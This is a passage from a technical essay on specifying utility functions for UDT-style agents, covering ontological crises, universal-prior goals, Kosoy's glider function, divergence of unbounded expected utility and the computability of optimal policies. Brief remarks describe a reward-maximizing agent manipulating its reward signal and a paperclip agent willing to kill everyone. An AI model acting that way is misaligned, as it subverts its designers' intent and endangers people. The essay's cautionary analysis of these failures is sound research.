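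Dai replied in the comments that we can't confidently rule out that the multiverse exists, or that we can care about it even if it doesn't. Because we are so uncertain about ethics, we also can't rule out that we *should* care about all of it. Dai concluded that we need to work out what caring about it would involve, even if we give these possibilities only modest credence. Dai added that the multiverse as a whole may be simpler than any one universe in it, since a very short program can run all programs by switching between them.

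Wyeth answered that a short program for everything isn't enough to predict our observations. We would also have to specify our location in the multiverse, which may take as many bits as the simpler theory saved. He also thought it circular to call the multiverse simple because it is easy to program on a universal machine. Still, he put the probability of some such multiverse at around 33%, and said the discussion had moved his intuitions slightly toward Dai's. Dai continued to ask how even a superintelligence could rule the idea out.

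Dai's reply is a persuasive reason not to dismiss the multiverse, but it doesn't address Wyeth's claim about competition. An agent that pays in counterfactual mugging ends up $100 poorer than its neighbors when the coin lands heads. If agents often sacrificed resources for other universes, those that kept everything in their own universe would have an advantage. That would give us reason to expect more selfish agents around us, but it wouldn't show that the others were wrong about what they valued.

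## Recognizing what the agent values inside an unfamiliar program

Even with a list of programs and a set of weights, the agent still needs to know what to look for inside each program. The world program in counterfactual mugging has a variable called `balance`, and the utility function reads it. A program that computes our universe would have no variable called `person` or `paperclip`. Its trace might be an enormous table of numbers describing quantum fields over time, and the designer would have to specify which patterns in the table count as paperclips.

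In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai calls for a faithful translation of our preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. If the translation is faithful, an agent that makes the program run as it prefers also gives us what we want. Finding a translation for even one known program would be hard, and a UDT agent needs one for every program on its list, some of which may describe laws of physics that nobody has thought of.

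### Ontological crises

An agent's ontology is the model of objects and states it uses to describe its environment. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them. It now predicts the world better but can no longer tell how well it is meeting its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

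Any agent that doesn't know its physics in advance can face such a crisis if its goal refers to things in the world. One way to avoid this is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. AIXI does this by maximizing a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the environment, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

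Simple-looking goals have the same problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives the example of an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. The article describes writing such an agent as a very difficult open problem, even with unlimited computing power, although we can apparently measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

De Blanc translates the new model back into the old one. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old model, and the utility of the new state is the average utility of the old states under that distribution. To find φ, de Blanc also uses a map in the other direction and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same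 prediction as we would directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A search program tries to minimize the total mismatch.

De Blanc tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the search was:

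| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Suppose the agent is at place 5 and moves left, which should take it to place 4. In the old model, it starts at place 4 and moves to place 3. The reverse map translates old place 3 into new place 4 with probability 0.715 and new place 3 with probability 0.283, so the prediction is mostly right. Only new place 5 corresponds to the old right end, so the agent should stand there, as de Blanc expected.

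De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also matches states only by their connections to the agent's actions and observations. Suppose the agent wants a coin to be heads up and can turn it over but never see it. A map that swaps heads and tails gives the same predictions as the correct map, so the search has no way to choose between them.

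De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a utility function for one model and have it translated to all other models before they turn the agent on. UDT needs something like this because its utility function covers every program from the start. A UDT agent therefore doesn't face an ontological crisis when it discovers new physics, but its designer has to solve the same problem in advance.

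### Making a string more probable

In December 2011, Slepnev proposed a way to avoid having to recognize anything inside a program. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* uses the universal prior, which gives a probability to every finite bit string. The designer chooses a string, such as one that describes the shape of a paperclip, and gives the agent the goal of making that string as probable as possible under that prior.

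An agent can influence the universal prior even though the prior is a fixed mathematical object, just as Slepnev's earlier agent could control the fixed value of U(). The definition of the universal prior refers to all programs, including those that contain the agent, so the agent's output helps determine the probabilities.

In the toy language with four programs, programs 0 and 110 return 7 and have weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Suppose program 10, with weight 1/4, contains the agent and returns whichever number the agent picks. The probability of 7 is then 5/8 if the agent picks 3 and 7/8 if it picks 7.

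In the full universal prior, some programs compute our universe and print a description of a particular region. If the agent bends a piece of wire in that region into a paperclip, these programs print the paperclip string, which makes that string more probable. The designer doesn't need to know the true physics, because the agent can look for programs that contain itself. Slepnev expects an agent with an Internet connection to remake our world until it "looks like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible".

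Slepnev thinks this agent would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone. Unlike AIXI, it probably wouldn't destroy itself by mining its own processor for silicon, since it finds itself running inside the programs it reasons about. He also warns against choosing strings that describe happy human brains. An agent with that goal might be better than one with no concern for people, but we would still lose many other things we value.

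Even an agent with the paperclip goal may not make paperclips. It is trying to raise the probability of a string that describes a paperclip's shape, and filling disks with copies of the string could also do that. Filling disks may work better than making paperclips if programs that read a disk are shorter than programs that scan a piece of wire and describe it.

### A goal about the prior as a whole

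Slepnev's method also allows goals that no utility function over strings can express. His example is an agent that wants a balance between paperclips and staples, so it minimizes |P(A) − P(B)|, where A is a paperclip string, B is a staple string and P is the universal prior.

In the toy language, let A be 7 and B be 3. The table shows the gap between their probabilities, first with the original program 0 and then with a version that returns 3:

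| Program 0 returns | Gap if the agent picks 3 | Gap if the agent picks 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5/8 − 1/4 = 3/8 | 7/8 − 0 = 7/8 |
| 3 | 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8 | 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8 |

The agent picks 3 in the first case and 7 in the second, although program 0 does not depend on the agent. An agent that maximized expected utility within the prior would add up P(x) · u(x) over all strings x. Its choice would affect only the contribution of program 10, which is u(3)/4 or u(7)/4. It would therefore make the same choice in both cases, or be indifferent in both, so no u can reproduce the preference for balance.

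These preferences are not separable, much like a preference for two bits to match. The agent can still maximize expected utility over its uncertainty about what the universal prior is. Slepnev describes this as choosing among several possible universal priors.

### How long is the decoder?

A commenter under Slepnev's post pointed out that the quantum state of computer memory looks nothing like the string stored in it. Another answered that a relatively short program could transform one into the other. Someone strongly doubted this, because finding and interpreting the memory might often take more data than specifying both the universe and the string.

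Golly, a program for running cellular automata, comes with a working computer built inside Conway's Game of Life. The skeptic suggested that anyone who thinks decoding is easy should run that computer for a while and then try to read its memory with a hex editor. The reply was that the claim about a short program had concerned a universe containing only the memory, which wasn't a very useful case.

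Whether the decoder is short enough depends on what we compare it with. Suppose the paperclip string is 1,000 bits long, our physics takes 500 bits to specify, and the right location takes 300. (Picking out one atom from the roughly 10^80 in the observable universe takes about 266 bits, and the program might need more to specify how chance events turned out.) A program that prints the string has a weight of about 2^(−1000) whatever the agent does, so it cancels out when the agent compares policies, and the agent still has a reason to act on the world.

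Programs that read very little of the world and supply the rest themselves cause more trouble. One such program finds a particular light switch and prints the paperclip string if the switch is on. Its length is 500 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,800 bits, so its weight is 2^(−1800). A program that reads the shape of a piece of wire needs 800 bits plus a decoder. With a 100-bit decoder, its weight is 2^(−900), far more than the switch program's. With a 1,200-bit decoder, its weight is 2^(−2000), and the switch program has 2^200 times as much.

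Another program prints the string if the switch is off, and the two would cancel if they were equally long. But if a quirk of the programming language makes one slightly shorter, the agent could care more about the switch than about the wire. So the decoder has to be shorter than the string it produces, which is easier for a long, detailed string than for the rough outline of a paperclip.

### Gliders outside the Game of Life

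Kosoy's 2015 proposal in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* also uses programs for decoding, but it scores entire universes instead of checking for one exact string. Its example is an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants gliders.

Life takes place on a square grid, where each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors becomes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell away diagonally after four steps. Since a cell affects only its neighbors at each step, the agent can influence only a limited but growing region, which Kosoy calls V. The agent's utility for a history h is

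U(h) = Σ β^t · n(t),

where n(t) is the number of gliders in V at time t, and β is a constant between 0 and 1 that makes later gliders count for less. Without β, the sum could grow forever.

Kosoy wants to release this agent from Life, so that it doesn't assume that its universe is a Life grid but looks for Life wherever it occurs. A universe is now any infinite sequence x of bits. An encoding f pairs each possible history of V with exactly one sequence, and f⁻¹ turns a sequence back into a history. These histories don't have to follow the rules of Life. Any arrangement of live and dead cells over time will do, so every sequence decodes into some history. The new utility function is

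U\*(x) = Σ β^t · (g(t) − c · b(t)).

The symbols refer to the history h = f⁻¹(x):

- W(h) is the set of cells whose states follow the rules of Life.
- g(t) is the number of gliders at time t within W(h).
- b(t) is the number of cells in V at time t that break the rules.
- c is a positive constant that determines how bad a broken rule is.

If the penalty c for each rule-breaking cell is 0.01, a moment with 5 gliders and 300 rule-breaking cells scores 5 − 3 = 2, the same as a moment with 2 gliders and no broken rules. Random bits score badly because gliders rarely appear by chance and about half the cells break the rules, since each has an even chance of being in the state the rules require.

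A commenter asked how this function could recognize a game of Life running on a laptop. Kosoy answered that if one program generates a description of our universe, another can extract the cells on the laptop and print them in the format f requires. The second program should be short, since the cells seem to have a natural encoding in the laptop's physical state. The combined program therefore has significant weight in the universal prior. The agent lives in the universe this program computes, so the agent's decisions affect the gliders it prints.

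This also makes the agent care about the distant future much more than the discount β alone would imply. If β is 0.9, a glider at step 1,000 counts for about 10^(−46) as much as one at the start. But some programs start printing only at step 1,000, like those in Dai's example of second 3^^^3, and their extra length reduces their weight far less than the discount would.

### Choosing the encoding

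The function U\* seems to depend heavily on the format f uses. For example, f might use 1 for a live cell, use 1 for a dead cell, or make each cell depend on whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Kosoy replies that short programs can convert between these formats, so changing f changes the weights by at most a bounded factor. The agent's actions should also have a very similar effect on the number of gliders in all three formats.

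A commenter objected that someone could rig the encoding f to make the agent do something silly whenever it sees a certain input. Many possible histories are consistent with that input, and the silly action is good in some of them. If f gives those histories short programs, they get large weights and the agent takes the silly action. Kosoy accepted that the weights depend on f in this way but said that choosing a universal machine raises the same problem. An encoding that produces the silly action is about as complex as a universal machine that does. The comparison is fair, but it means the designer has two arbitrary choices to get right.

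### What does the work of finding gliders?

In the longest objection to Kosoy's formula, a commenter argued that it has to get its knowledge of gliders from somewhere. If f identifies gliders in physics, then most of the work is in defining f. The other possibility is that the universal prior favors explanations of the world at several levels, from particles up to gliders, and the agent picks out the level it cares about. The commenter saw three problems with that:

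- The shortest programs will probably describe only physics.
- If they do include higher levels, these may not be the levels that people use.
- If the agent cares only about programs that contain a perfect game of Life, it is relying on a very strange coincidence, since a single cosmic ray could spoil the game.

Kosoy replied that the commenter was treating x as a record of what an observer sees, as in the usual theory of prediction. In Kosoy's approach, the sequence has no fixed relation to any description of the physical universe. Many programs compute our universe, but only those that print it in a format f can read matter to the agent's decision.

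This answers much of the objection. The shortest program can be pure physics, as long as a slightly longer one adds a decoder, and nobody has to write the decoder. The cosmic ray doesn't defeat the reply either, because a flipped cell incurs the penalty c at that moment and the cells after it can follow the rules from the new state. However, the reply depends on the decoder being short, which the skeptic under Slepnev's post doubted. If it is long, a program that reads one switch and prints a grid full of gliders could again outweigh one that reads the laptop.

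The commenter preferred to give the universal prior a built-in procedure for simulating Life. Programs that predict the world well could then be shorter if they used the procedure, and we could find games of Life by seeing where they used it. But a program could include its own simulator without becoming much longer, particularly if cosmic rays make the real game differ slightly from the built-in one. To discourage this, we could make the built-in procedure faster, or let it provide information about the game that programs can't get elsewhere. The commenter said both remedies have serious flaws.

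### From gliders to people

Kosoy suggests that human preferences have a similar form. People understand the world through an innate model, inherited or acquired in early childhood, that consists mostly of other people, their emotions and their interactions. If we replaced the Game of Life with this model, the agent would care about anything that a short program could decode into one of the model's concepts. Kosoy's examples are biological humans and whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular brains. The agent would also care, but less, about things that take a longer program to decode. Kosoy compares this to the novelist Greg Egan's dust theory, in which scattered events can make up a conscious mind if some way of interpreting them yields one.

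The rules of Life fit in a sentence, but nobody has written down the innate model. A decoder that turns particles into grief or friendship would probably also be much longer than one that turns a laptop's memory into cells. And the innate model is wrong about some things. The glider maximizer has a reason to make its universe obey the rules of Life, because broken rules reduce its utility. A human version with the same penalty would have a reason to make the world fit our innate beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

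There may also be no correct translation to find. In a discussion under *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one side argued that without a true boundary between diamonds and other things, no fact determines what we are asking a system to identify, so we can't guarantee that the system is safe. The other side replied that assuming such a boundary means assuming that someone has already extended our intuitions about diamonds to every case, which is the problem to be solved. Brain emulations are a harder case than diamonds. Kosoy's function counts them because their decoders are short, but someone who thinks that an emulation isn't a person would call this a mistranslation, and a complete description of the physics wouldn't settle the disagreement.

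## Whether expected utility over all programs exists and can be computed

Both Dai's formula and Kosoy's glider function require the agent to add up utilities over its list of programs. With two programs, as in counterfactual mugging, this is simple. If the list contains every program, the sum has infinitely many terms and may have no finite value. Even if every policy has a finite expected utility, there may be no best policy, only an endless series of better ones. And if a best policy exists, there may be no way to compute it.

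### Short programs with enormous utilities

The sum converges when utility is bounded. The weights of prefix-free programs add up to at most 1, so if every program's utility lies between −100 and 100, the total does too.

Suppose that utility is computable but unbounded. For any number n, we can write a program that searches through possible universes, calculates the utility of each, and prints the first one with a utility above n². These programs differ only in n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write in binary, so each program's weight is about 1/n times a constant. Multiplied by a utility of more than n², this gives a contribution of more than n times the constant. The contributions grow with n, so the sum diverges.

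This calculation slightly underestimates the program's length, because a program in a prefix-free language has to mark where n ends. It can do this by encoding the length of n first, which adds about 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. The table compares the two cases and omits the constant, which multiplies every contribution by the same small fraction.

| n | Bits in plain binary | Contribution | Bits in a prefix-free code | Contribution |
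|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 977 | 16 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 954,000 | 28 | 3,700 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 931,000,000 | 38 | 3,600,000 |

The correction slows the growth but doesn't stop it. We could also make the program search for a utility above 2ⁿ, which would outgrow the extra bits much faster.

### De Blanc's theorems

The argument above uses weights of 2 to the power of minus the program's length. A more general result comes from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. An agent feeds a whole number into an unknown environment and gets a whole number back. It has tried finitely many inputs so far and is considering a new one, k. De Blanc assumes the following:

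- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that returns a number for all inputs and fits the results so far.
- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and a program can compute a positive lower bound for it from the function's position in a list of all programs.
- The agent's utility depends on the environment's output, and its absolute value is at least as large as some unbounded computable function of that output.

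The expected utility of trying k is then undefined, because the series doesn't converge. The series always converges when the utility function is bounded, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

Let B(j) be the largest output on input k among programs 0 to j, ignoring those that never halt. The proof relies on the fact that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that some computable function F were at least as large as B from some point on. Adding a constant to F would make it larger than B everywhere. But a program can refer to its own position in the list, so we could write a program, at some position p, that calculates and returns F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which contradicts F being larger than B everywhere.

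The rest of the proof turns these outputs into utilities:

1. For each j, take the program whose output is B(j).
2. Build a hypothesis that fits the agent's data and otherwise returns an output whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j).
3. The hypothesis has a computable lower bound on its probability, so B(j) exceeds 1 divided by that bound for infinitely many j.
4. In all those cases, probability times utility has an absolute value of at least 1. A series with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

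Making the weights shrink faster than 2^(−length) therefore doesn't help if a program can still compute positive lower bounds for them.

De Blanc's second paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), extended the result to agents that act and perceive repeatedly. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find perceptions that guarantee a utility below any given level, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Both results hold after any finite amount of experience.

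### A failed counterexample

A 2011 LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, tried to construct an unbounded utility function with a finite expected value. It numbers the possible environments 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives environment i a probability of 3/4^i. These probabilities add up to 1. Environment i never returns more than 2^i, and utility equals the number returned. The expected utility is therefore at most

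3 × (2/4 + 4/16 + 8/64 + …) = 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3.

The arithmetic is right, but the example doesn't satisfy de Blanc's first assumption, which requires the agent to consider every computable function that fits its data. The post leaves most of them out. One commenter described a function that matches environment 4 on all the inputs the agent has tried and returns −k on any other input k. This function fits the data as well as environment 4 does but isn't on the list, and the poster conceded the point.

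The example does show that an agent can have unbounded utility if it rules out enough possibilities. It would have to give zero probability to hypotheses that its evidence has not refuted. One such hypothesis, given by the poster, is that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011.

Another commenter thought the theorem was easy to oversell, because it requires a computable lower bound on the probability of program n even when nobody knows whether program n is a meaningful hypothesis. The objection is fair for probability distributions in general, but the universal prior has such bounds, because they depend on a program's length, which can be read without knowing whether the program halts.

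### Applying the result to lists of programs

The agents in de Blanc's 2009 paper try to predict an environment, and their utility depends on what they observe of it. De Blanc calls this dependence on observations perhaps the paper's most questionable assumption, because it is like caring about your perception of your family rather than about your family. A UDT agent's utility depends on how programs run, so the paper's theorems don't apply to it directly.

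The simple argument about n² carries over if the list includes all programs, weighted by something like the universal prior, and a single computable standard of utility, with no upper limit, applies to all of them. Dai's definition requires neither condition. Expected utility over finitely many programs can't diverge if each has a finite utility, and a designer can choose a different bounded utility function for each program.

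One might hope that the huge terms cancel when a UDT agent compares policies, since a program that prints a universe with utility above n² does so whatever the agent returns. But slightly longer programs do depend on the agent:

```
G(n):  if S("offer") == "yes":
           print the first universe with utility above n * n
       else:
           print a universe with utility 0
```

The code of S adds the same length for every n, so the advantage G(n) gives "yes" grows with n. Swapping the two branches produces programs that give "no" an equal advantage. The difference in expected utility between the two policies then has infinitely many large positive and negative terms, so it is undefined too.

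### What it costs to make the sum converge

De Blanc considers bounded utility the simplest remedy, and Kosoy also assumes it in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*. Bounded utility has a drawback when an agent is already doing well. Suppose the highest possible utility is 1, and an agent has secured 0.99999. It would refuse a gamble with a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing everything, even if winning meant filling a billion more galaxies with happy people, because winning could add at most 0.00001.

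A commenter under Kosoy's post doubted that a bounded utility function suits people who might live forever. Kosoy replied that such a function can still give extra utility to an infinite life. For example, T years of life could have a utility of 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and living forever could have a utility of 2. The commenter liked this but remained unsure, and added that perhaps we should give up numerical utilities altogether because of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger's wildly implausible promise of a reward dominates the calculation because the reward is so large.

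Another remedy is to give less weight to programs in which more is at stake, for example by dividing each weight by 1 plus the gap between the best and worst utilities that any policy could achieve in that program. If one life is worth 1, the weight of a universe where the agent could save 10^50 people would be divided by about 10^50, as though its program were 166 bits longer. If the weights are beliefs, this means considering a universe less likely because more is at stake in it. These weights also have no computable lower bound. A commenter on the 2011 post suggested something similar, and others pointed out that it fails because calculating such a weight might mean waiting for a program that never halts.

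Reducing the weights and bounding the utilities have the same effect on an agent with separable preferences, because its choices depend only on the product of weight and utility.

Dai also proposed limiting how much an agent can care about parts of a program. In an earlier comment that Kosoy quotes, he says that if he values parts of a universe independently, their weights limit his utilities for them too. A moment early in a very long history takes fewer bits to specify than a typical later one, so it has more weight. The total can't diverge, but some lives count for less only because they are harder to locate. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this discounting "really suspicious". Kosoy answered that without a penalty for distant places, our utility would be dominated by Boltzmann brains, minds that form briefly by chance in a universe that lasts long enough.

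De Blanc also suggests using a utility function that no program can compute, such as the complexity of what the agent perceives, meaning the length of the shortest program that prints it. A complex sequence needs a long program, so a high utility always comes with a low weight. This makes expected utility converge under de Blanc's sample prior, where program number i has a weight proportional to 2^(−i), but not under the universal prior. Most numbers near n have a complexity of about log₂ n and a weight of at least about 1/(n (log₂ n)²), so each contributes at least about 1/(n log₂ n) to the expected utility, and these terms add up to infinity.

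### Unbounded preferences without a universal prior

Paul Christiano's 2022 post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* finds a similar problem without using the universal prior or real-valued utilities, which someone who cares without limit might otherwise blame. It starts from preferences between lotteries and a dominance principle: replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better.

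Suppose there are outcomes X0, X1, X2 and so on. X1 is better than X0, and each later outcome is so good that an even chance of it or X0 is better than getting the previous outcome for certain. Consider this lottery:

| Prize | X0 | X1 | X2 | X3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 | … |

Suppose we replace X0 with X1, and every other prize with an even chance of X0 or the next prize up. Each replacement is an improvement, but the resulting lottery is the same as the original. The new probability of X0 is half of 2/3, or 1/3. The probability of X1 is the 1/3 that X0 had before, the probability of X2 is half of 1/3, and so on. By dominance, the lottery is therefore better than itself.

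If there are also arbitrarily bad outcomes, a much weaker form of dominance fails. For example, suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of −3, a 1/4 chance of 9, a 1/8 chance of −27, a 1/16 chance of 81, and so on. The first two outcomes contribute −1.5 + 2.25 = 0.75 to the expected utility, the next two contribute about 1.69, and every later pair is also positive, so the lottery seems better than 0. But if we leave the −1.5 on its own and pair the 9 with the −27, that pair contributes 2.25 − 3.375 = −1.125. Every later pair is also negative, so the lottery seems worse than 0.

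Christiano considers ignoring small probabilities, or treating all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable, but both also violate dominance. Giving up unbounded utility is the easiest solution, though he points out that people may not be free to reject their own preferences. For someone who keeps unbounded preferences, he favors no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty. An agent that uses the universal prior would find it hard to avoid lotteries like these. According to a comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a program can pick a target utility at random and search for an outcome that reaches it, so the prior contains such a lottery for any unbounded computable utility function.

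The argument is weaker if the weights measure how much the agent cares about each program. It assumes that two lotteries are identical when every prize has the same total probability in both. A UDT agent whose utility function takes a whole vector of histories may care which program contains which prize, so for this agent the rearrangement could be a real change.

### When there is no best policy

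Bounded utility doesn't guarantee that there is a best policy. Kosoy's example is an agent that can press a button at time 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. At each moment, waiting seems harmless because the agent can press the button later. If it always reasons this way, it never presses it and gets 0.

Kosoy blames the utility function. The histories in which the agent presses the button only at time 10, only at time 100, only at time 1,000 and so on agree with the history of never pressing for longer and longer, so they converge to it. Each has a utility of 1, but never pressing has a utility of 0. Kosoy would allow only upper semicontinuous utility functions, which means that when histories converge to a limit, the utility of the limit can't be lower than the value their utilities approach. If pressing at time t were worth 0.9^t, for example,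 the utilities would fall toward 0, the utility of never pressing, and delay would reduce the agent's utility. A utility function that gives extra credit for living forever is also allowed, because the utilities of longer and longer lives approach 1 and the infinite life has a utility of 2.

An agent that scores whole policies in advance can solve the original button problem by choosing to press at time 1. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) describes a harder case. The agent outputs *a* or *b* at each step, and its utility is 1 − 1/n if its first *b* comes at step n, or 0 if it never outputs *b*. Waiting until step 10 gives 0.9, and waiting until step 100 gives 0.99. Every policy that eventually outputs *b* is worse than one that waits a step longer, so there is no best policy. An agent that keeps looking for the highest achievable utility will output *a* forever and get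 0.

Mennen's utility function takes a program and the agent's actions as input, which makes it closer to Dai's than AIXI's reward signal is. He proves that a best policy exists if utility is bounded and continuous. Continuity here means that the utilities of converging action sequences approach the utility of their limit. The proof takes a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest possible value. If there are finitely many actions, some subsequence of these policies agrees on more and more inputs and converges to a limiting policy. Continuity ensures that the limiting policy achieves the value that the others approach. Upper semicontinuity is enough for this argument, since the limiting policy only has to do at least that well.

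If the utility function isn't continuous, Mennen suggests choosing a tiny number ε at the start, picking any policy whose value is within ε of the highest possible value, and following it forever. This suits a UDT agent because such an agent already commits to a policy in advance.

### Why discounting weakens

Bounded utility functions often discount the future, as the glider function does with its factor β. Discounting also helps with continuity, because very distant events can change the total only slightly. But as with the gliders, the universal prior undoes much of the discounting, because slightly longer programs start printing later.

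Starting at time t adds about K(t) to the program's length, where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. Events at time t therefore keep at least about 2^(−K(t)) of the original program's weight, however small β^t is.

In the glider example, the discount factor at step 1,000 was about 10^(−46). The number 1,000 takes 16 bits in the prefix-free code from the table, so a program that starts at that step has about 2^(−16) (1/65,536) of the original weight, up to a constant factor.

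Kosoy thinks the resulting discount, 2^(−K(t)), falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. We can use any such function to build a prefix-free code that gives shorter descriptions to times where the function is larger, so 2^(−K(t)) can't fall below it by more than a constant factor. Kosoy also sees less reason to use an exponential discount. People usually defend it by saying that preferences shouldn't depend on when we start counting, but here every universe is a sequence with a definite first bit.

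The agent's total utility stays finite, since the weights still add up to at most 1. But a designer who wants an agent to care only about the next century can't ensure this by discounting later years.

### Approximating the sum

Even a well-defined expected utility may be impossible to compute exactly. To estimate the universal prior, we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to an output's weight whenever a program returns it. The estimate never falls, and it converges to the true weight. In the toy language with four programs, the estimate for the output 7 soon reaches 5/8. But program 111 is still running, and if we don't know that it never halts, we can't tell whether the true weight is 5/8 or 3/4.

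In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call a quantity limit computable if a program can keep revising an estimate that converges to the true value. We can stop the program at any time and use its current answer, but we can't generally tell how accurate that answer is. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because no ordinary program can approximate one that isn't.

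AIXI does not meet this standard, partly because of ties. The agent may be unable to establish that two actions have exactly the same value. Its estimates of the two values could keep converging while their order keeps switching, so the agent would never settle on one action. Leike and Hutter show that an agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can be limit computable.

AIXI can test an action by running its environments with that action as input. A UDT agent can't always do this, because its world program may contain a rewritten copy of the agent, as in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem.

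### Comparing real-valued utilities

Slepnev's halting-oracle agent proves the exact utility of each action and then picks the action with the highest utility. The 2012 LessWrong post *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that picking the highest can fail when the utilities are real numbers.

Two fractions are easy to compare, but a program that searches for the first differing digit of two real numbers runs forever if they are equal. When ordinary programs generate the digits, a halting oracle can determine whether the search would halt. But in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the world program can call the oracle too, so the digits of a utility may depend on the oracle's answers. An oracle for ordinary programs can't always determine whether two such numbers are equal.

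Real numbers also have no standard written form. A proof could describe a utility as "the number that is 5 if A() = 1 and 3 otherwise". To compare this number with 4, the agent would have to know what it is going to do.

The post proposes an agent that needs no oracle. For a fixed amount of time, it looks for proofs of statements such as "if A() = 1 then U() is at least u", where u is a fraction, and then takes the action with the highest proved bound. If one action yields π and the other yields 3.1, a proof that the first yields at least 3.14 is enough for the agent to choose it. In Newcomb's problem, the agent will find the bound of 1,000,000 for taking one box if it has enough time. As with Slepnev's first agent, a false statement that an action yields high utility can't mislead it if the proof system is sound.

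This brings back the time limit that the oracle was meant to remove. In the comments, someone suggested also finding upper bounds and acting once the ranges for different actions no longer overlap. The post's author objected that a spurious proof could put the utility of taking one box at exactly 0. The reply was that the chicken rule prevents such proofs. But if two actions yield the same utility, their ranges always overlap, and the agent never acts.

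### Programs that return nothing

In the toy language, 1/8 of the weight belongs to a program that never halts. One option is to divide the other weights by 7/8 so that they add up to 1. But if the agent's policy affects which programs halt, this rescaling can give the agent a reason to keep low-utility programs from halting. Suppose one program always yields a utility of 10, and another, with the same weight, either yields 4 or runs forever, depending on the policy. If both halt, the average is 7. If the second runs forever, the average after rescaling is 10.

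Leike and Hutter examine how such repairs affect computability for programs that print endless sequences. The unmodified universal prior can be approximated from below. Rescaling it at each step in a standard way makes it only limit computable. If we remove every program that eventually stops printing, the result isn't even limit computable, because we would have to know which programs continue forever.

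*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and compares two interpretations of the missing probability. The usual interpretation is that it is the chance that the agent's history ends, which amounts to death, so the designer has to assign utilities to finite histories. The other is that it represents ignorance about how the history continues. The agent then uses whichever distribution of the missing probability over the possible continuations gives the lowest expected utility. The paper formalizes this with the Choquet integral, which defines averages for non-additive probabilities.

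Whether stopping is interpreted as death or ignorance can change which action is better. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the environment stops before giving the reward. Rewards at step t are weighted by 2^(−t), so always taking action 1 gives a total of 1. If stopping means death, always taking action 2 has an expected total of only 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per step, since 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. The expected total for action 2 is then 4/3, which makes it better than action 1. When all rewards are at least 0 and a reward of 0 is possible, the two interpretations agree, because the worst continuation gives 0 at every step, the same as death.

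Wyeth and Hutter prove that the pessimistic value can be approximated from below if utility is continuous, never negative, and can itself be approximated from below. The same is true of the value of the best policy. Under the death interpretation, it may not be possible to approximate the value from below when rewards can be negative. They acknowledge that their result doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's approximation of AIXI, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

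In UDT, a program that never halts needn't represent either death or ignorance. The designer can simply assign a utility to ⊥, the symbol for returning nothing. But it is hard to choose one that helps with both existence and computation. Here is the button problem as a program:

```
R():  t = 1
      while S(t) != "press":  t = t + 1
      return t
```

If ⊥ is the worst possible result, we can approximate the expected utility of a policy from below. We start by assuming that no program halts, and raise the total each time one does. But if returning t has utility 1 − 1/t and ⊥ has utility 0, R() has no best policy, for the same reason as in Mennen's example.

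If running forever (⊥) is at least as good as every output, bounded utilities are upper semicontinuous and a best policy exists. The estimates then approach the true value from above. However, the best policy for R() is never to press the button, and the agent may have a reason to make other programs run forever too.

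## Preferences over outputs the agent has not yet worked out

An agent may be unable to choose because it doesn't know what the programs return, even if the list of programs is short and its utility function is bounded. Dai doesn't specify how the agent's mathematical intuition works, and an agent that relies on proofs, like Slepnev's, may have to act before it finds one.

### Outputs that can't occur

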